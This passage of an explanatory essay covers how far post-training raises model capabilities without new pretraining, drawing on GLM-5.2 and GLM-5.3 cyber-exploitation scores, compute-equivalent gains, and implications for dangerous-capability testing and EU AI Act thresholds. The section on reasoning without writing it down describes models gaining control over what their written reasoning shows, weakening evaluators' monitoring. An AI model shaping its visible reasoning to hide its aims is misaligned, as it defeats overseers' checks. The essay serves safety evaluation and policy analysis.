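The same checker mistakes also distort training, because reinforcement learning makes whatever the checker accepts more common. If a base model catches up with the trained model after a thousand attempts, that is therefore good evidence of elicitation in programming but weak evidence in essay writing. For essays, the evidence would be stronger if the base model caught up within a few attempts and human readers agreed that the responses were good.

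## How far can a model improve without new pretraining, and what does that mean for safety tests?

Most controlled experiments on post-training use small models. Commercial releases are larger, but developers usually improve the base model and the post-training together, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Occasionally a developer builds two releases on the same base, which makes the effect of further post-training much easier to see.

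### Two releases from one base model

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and every gain comes from post-training.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (harder version) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
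| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| CyberGym (finding software vulnerabilities) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting them) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 | 39 | 130 |

The score for finding vulnerabilities rose by 7 points, while the score for exploiting them more than doubled. Z.ai reports that cyber capability developed faster than the company expected as it scaled up post-training.

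The table doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 could have matched GLM-5.3 with more attempts. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.2 solved 39 tasks (4.5%) in a single run with a six-hour limit. If it had the same 4.5% chance on every task, four attempts at each would solve about 17%, more than the 15% that GLM-5.3 solved in one. But if it solved the same 39 tasks every time, more attempts would add nothing. Raising the time limit from two hours to six took GLM-5.2 from 29 tasks to 39, whereas the new post-training raised the two-hour score from 29 to 105.

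Z.ai describes its security test settings in detail for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2, so differences in the software around the model may explain part of the rise. Z.ai also doesn't describe the contents of the post-training data in the model card. If the data included worked exploits from a stronger model, GLM-5.3 may have learned methods that its base model lacked.

Despite its improvement in coding, GLM-5.3 ranked eighth in following instructions among the nine main models that Goldstein and colleagues tested on LIFT-Bench, the document-drafting test described earlier. It averaged 0.73. On tasks whose constraints applied to the whole response, it came last with 0.60, behind the much weaker GPT-5 nano with 0.71. There is no score for GLM-5.2, so it is unclear whether post-training raised or lowered the model's ability to follow instructions.

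DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, are an older pair. With written reasoning, R1 got much further than V3 on the running-total task described earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites an estimate that R1's reasoning training took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations and cost about \$1 million, some 20% of the cost of pretraining V3. The comparison isn't entirely clean because DeepSeek had partly trained V3 on the output of an earlier version of R1, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*.

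### How much did pretraining contribute?

In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of its base models alone. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported their log-perplexity, the logarithm of the perplexity measure used for long texts, on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means that the typical probability a base model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year at first and then by about 17% a year.

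The Don't Worry About the Vase post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores despite coming almost three years apart. It concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is only moderately strong. OpenAI changed its tokenizer during the period, which may have affected the scores, and the held-out dataset is small. Two base models can also predict code equally well but differ in what they know about medicine.

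Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless describes most other methods as "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. Both views are compatible with large gains from post-training, since a base model may contain a lot that earlier post-training failed to bring out.

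*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that pretraining sets the true ceiling on performance because post-training can't elicit a capability the model never acquired. That premise is true by definition if eliciting means drawing out what is already there, but the conclusion doesn't follow because post-training can also teach. For example, models have learned recent news events and made-up string functions through post-training.

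*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) provides better evidence that pretraining matters. Researchers pretrained models of 10 sizes with 11 different amounts of compute, then fine-tuned them on puzzles. At each size, models with more pretraining consistently did better after fine-tuning. This shows that pretraining gives later training a better starting point, but not that it determines the model's final performance.

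Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how fast models improve when the quality of the base model stays constant. Ivanov measured how well the base models of 19 open reasoning models predicted recent text (their perplexity), then fitted a formula that predicts a combined benchmark score from perplexity and release date. At fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the overall rate for the best open models, which was 13.3 points a year.

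The estimate matters for policy because Pachocki proposes using perplexity in shared safety standards, and developers could agree to cap it. Ivanov infers that a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for closed models. "At most" seems too strong, because some open models may have improved by learning from the answers of other models with better pretraining, and a cap on everyone would remove that source of improvement. But developers would probably move more money and staff into post-training.

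Reinforcement learning may also become too expensive to supply such gains for long. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compared OpenAI's reasoning models and found that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much computation to answer. Developers could afford such increases because they started with very little reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek increased R1's reasoning training 10,000-fold, that training would cost about 2,000 times as much as pretraining V3. Better data and methods could still bring gains without that much computation.

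### Reasoning without writing it down

The ability to solve problems without a chain of thought (written intermediate steps) seems to depend particularly closely on pretraining. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) found that base models with lower perplexity reasoned better without one, and that some changes to the architecture also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a later collection of evidence, also found a strong correlation between base-model perplexity and what the fine-tuned model can do without written reasoning.

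This fits the contrast between V3 and R1. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use written steps, while better pretraining seems to increase how much it can do without them. But the evidence is partly correlational, and developers who improve pretraining often improve other things at the same time.

Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning shows. Evaluators often read this reasoning to check what a model is trying to do. They may learn less from it after new pretraining, because the model can do more without writing out its reasoning, and after further post-training, because it has more control over what it writes.

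### Measuring post-training in units of pretraining

A 10-point gain in mathematics and a 10-point gain in general knowledge may differ greatly in importance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a higher score after an enhancement such as fine-tuning or a better prompt. If a model without the enhancement would need compute $C'$ to reach the same score, then

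$$\mathrm{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Their example is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore above 20, because 20 times as much ordinary pretraining wasn't enough to match Toolformer. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as Toolformer's pretraining.

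The gain varies widely between tasks. For InstructGPT, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of over 3,900 on instruction following but found none on many other language benchmarks. They took their data from other people's experiments and don't have high confidence in any single figure.

A large compute-equivalent gain also doesn't show that a model learned anything. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt produced a gain of over 26 on one set of language tests, even though prompting doesn't change the weights. The measure reflects how useful an enhancement is, regardless of whether it elicits an existing ability or creates a new one.

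Epoch AI made newer estimates for reasoning models. It fitted a curve to the relationship between pretraining compute and scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, an early reasoning model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimate was about 9 times as much. For the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the central estimate was about 10 times, with individual results between 1 and 100 times.

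Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the Claude gain, so each accounted for a factor of roughly 3. These are rough estimates, partly because Epoch AI had to assume that each pair of models shared a base model. The benefit depended on the task, and about a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable pairs showed essentially no improvement.

### What a dangerous-capability test must allow for

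Developers and outside evaluators test whether models could help with serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. Suppose an evaluator had tested GLM-5.2 and treated 10% on ExploitGym as dangerous. The model scored 4.5% and would have passed, but Z.ai later reached 15% with the same base model.

If the later training elicited an ability that GLM-5.2 already had, the evaluator understated the risk and should have tried harder to elicit it. That means giving the model many attempts, good tools, worked examples and enough time, undoing any training that makes it refuse, and fine-tuning it briefly on similar tasks. If the later training created the ability, the original result was correct but no longer applied after Z.ai trained the model further.

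Evaluators don't always need to know which explanation is right. If fine-tuning during a test teaches the model something new, that is a flaw in a study of what pretraining provides, but it matters much less in a safety test. If an evaluator can create a dangerous ability for a few thousand dollars, so can many other people. A safety test should therefore measure what someone could get the model to do within a realistic budget.

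Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of pretraining and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate of \$50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. Fine-tuning a model of that price would therefore typically cost less than \$500,000 and sometimes less than \$5,000. A failed attempt to elicit an ability is also weak evidence that the model lacks it, just as failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists.

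Open models need especially careful testing before release, because anyone with the weights can continue the training and the developer can't take the weights back. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai decided to run safety tests before releasing the weights because the model had become better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026), the company planned to release the weights two weeks after launch. The tests have to cover what other people could add through further training as well as what Z.ai has already trained.

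Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin before a model reaches the capability level considered dangerous. The GLM models' results show that the size of this buffer is hard to choose. Their ExploitGym score more than tripled, so if the danger level were 10%, protective measures would have had to begin at about 3%. Their CyberGym score rose by less than a tenth. A single buffer for all cyber skills would therefore have been too small for exploitation or needlessly large for finding vulnerabilities.

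A developer that keeps its weights private can instead repeat the tests. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 had two triggers for a new full assessment. The first was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation. The second was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation work. The second trigger is useful because it doesn't depend on a correct estimate of how much post-training improved the model. But six months is a long time if a model's cyber skills can develop faster than the developer expects.

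### When does a modified model count as a new one?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, so regulators must decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission counted further training by the original developer as part of the same model's life cycle, so GLM-5.3 would not have been a new model, separate from GLM-5.2, under those guidelines.

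A compute threshold is practical because a company can calculate how much compute it will use before it starts training, and the many businesses that make small adjustments to existing models fall below the threshold. But compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes what a model can do. If another company had turned V3 into R1, its reasoning training would have used about 20% of the original compute, well below the threshold. Toolformer's fine-tuning used about 0.1%, less than 1/300 of the threshold.

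Total training compute can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less compute because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A regulator who ranked the two models by compute would have paid more attention to GPT-4.5, the older one.

A direct check of capabilities would be a better way to decide when to repeat a safety test. A developer could run a short set of dangerous tasks after any substantial post-training and repeat the full assessment if the scores rose. The set should include tasks that the current model nearly always fails, since GLM-5.3's largest proportional gains came on tests where GLM-5.2 had scored below 5%.
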